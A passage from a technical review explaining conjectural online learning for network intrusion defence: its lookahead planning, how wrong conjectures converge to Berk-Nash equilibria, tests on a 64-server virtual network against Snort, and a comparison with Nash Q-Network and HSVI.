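E[c₀ + γc₁ + … + γ^(ℓ−1) c_(ℓ−1) + γ^ℓ J(b_ℓ)],

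where c is the cost of each step and J(b_ℓ) is the estimated cost of continuing with the base strategy from the belief reached after ℓ steps. The defender then takes the first action in the plan and repeats the process with the next alert.

Unlike an interactive POMDP, COL represents the attacker's reasoning with one number, the attacker's lookahead. It can do this partly because it assumes that the attacker knows both the state and the defender's conjectures, so the defender does not have to guess what the attacker believes.

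Hammar and colleagues prove a limit on how far the plan can fall short of a best response. If the conjecture correctly predicts the next ℓ steps, the shortfall is at most 2γ^ℓ/(1 − γ) times that of the base strategy. With γ = 0.9, this factor is 18 for one step and falls below 1 only when the defender looks at least 29 steps ahead. Computing time grows exponentially with ℓ, so in practice experiments support short lookahead more than this bound does.

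### What wrong conjectures converge to

Hammar and colleagues prove that, even if the truth is not among the candidates, Bayes' rule concentrates on those that best predict the observations, provided that the game itself stops changing. They measure the fit of a conjecture θ̄ by

K(θ̄) = E[ln(P(observation | truth) / P(observation | θ̄))],

which is zero for a conjecture that predicts as well as the truth does.

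Suppose alerts occur in 30% of steps, but the defender considers only two possible rates, 10% and 60%. K is 0.154 for the first and 0.184 for the second, so the defender's belief moves towards 10%. If it started with equal probabilities and saw 30 alerts in 100 steps, it would favour 10% by about 20 to 1. More data would make it more confident in 10%, even though both rates are wrong.

A Berk-Nash equilibrium is a stable outcome of this kind of learning. In Hammar and colleagues' version, it has three properties:

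- Each player does as well as possible given its conjectures and its limited lookahead.
- Each player's conjectures are the best available fit to the observations that this play produces.
- The long-run distribution of the defender's beliefs stays the same.

In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player responds to what it thinks the other does, whereas in a Nash equilibrium it responds to what the other actually does. A player's mistaken belief can last indefinitely because no alternative it considers fits the evidence better. For example, a defender that recovers its servers at the first sign of trouble may never see enough of a long intrusion to correct a wrong idea of how one develops.

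COL may never settle, because the required long-run distribution does not always exist. If it does settle, it reaches a Berk-Nash equilibrium. This is also a perfect Bayesian equilibrium if the players' conjectures predict their observations exactly and both players have unlimited lookahead. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that remains one from every belief the defender might reach, with beliefs that follow Bayes' rule. Unless both conditions hold, a Berk-Nash equilibrium does not limit exploitability, since a new attacker may not behave as the defender conjectures.

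### Tests on a virtual network

Hammar and colleagues built a virtual copy of a network with 64 servers and ran real scans, password attacks and exploits on it. They used about 100,000 alert measurements to make their simulations realistic. The defender took five steps in one simulation to identify whether the attacker looked one or two steps ahead, and 18 steps in another to identify whether the network had 12 clients or 9. The defender's costs rose with the size of its error. Its cost oscillated when both sides used reinforcement learning to learn best responses to each other, but was much steadier under COL.

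The final experiment ran on the virtual network itself and compared COL with Snort, the intrusion detector that also served as a baseline for T-FP. The defender had to decide whether to block the address behind each alert. Halfway through, the pattern of alerts changed:

| Traffic | Medium-priority alerts, before and after | High-priority alerts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 10%, then 30% | 5%, then 30% |
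| Attacker | 30%, then 10% | 30%, then 80% |

At first, the attacker's traffic was three times as likely as a client's to cause a medium-priority alert. After the change it was only a third as likely, so a rule that blocked traffic causing these alerts was now more likely to block a client's traffic than the attacker's. COL and a fixed Snort rule for high-priority alerts blocked the least client traffic, while COL and a fixed rule for medium-priority alerts blocked the most attacker traffic.

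This shows that COL can adapt when the network changes, but it was an easy test of the method's main ideas. The attacker attacked at every step, whatever the defender did. Both true alert patterns were among the defender's two candidates, so its model included the true possibilities, unlike the models of NotPetya's victims.

COL took between 7 and 195 minutes to converge, depending mainly on how many lookaheads the defender considered. Neural fictitious self-play took about 919 minutes to get close to convergence and fictitious play about 4,800, while HSVI did not converge. PPO took 9 minutes against a fixed attacker. Hammar and colleagues caution that these times are not directly comparable because the methods look for different solutions. A Nash equilibrium is harder to reach than a Berk-Nash equilibrium but provides stronger guarantees.

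### Choosing between the approaches

| | Nash Q-Network | HSVI for one-sided games | Conjectural online learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer must supply | A simulator that gives both sides' observations and actions | The complete rules and probabilities of the game | The basic rules, and candidates for what is unknown |
| Access to an opponent in training | Yes, a learning attacker whose observations the critic can see | No, the solver computes the attacker's strategy | No, the defender learns from alerts during play |
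| Guarantee | None | Within ε of the game value | Best-fitting conjectures if the game stops changing, and a Berk-Nash equilibrium if play settles |
| Largest network tested | 13 hosts | 17 machines, with simplified beliefs | 64 servers |

Network size is a poor guide to how hard each problem was. The 64-server game has only 65 states and two actions per side, because its state includes only how many servers the attacker holds, not which ones. Horák and colleagues' 17-machine game has up to 32,769 states, and the attacker chooses among whole routes. COL scales well partly because its designers left out the choice of target, as they did in the optimal stopping game.

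Of the three, only the Nash Q-Network has been tried on anything close to the full set of CAGE 2 actions, and it performed badly. A designer who can write down the rules of a small network would do better to solve it as a one-sided game. Even if that network is too simple to be useful otherwise, its exact game value would let researchers measure the true exploitability of defenders trained on it by PPO, self-play or PSRO.
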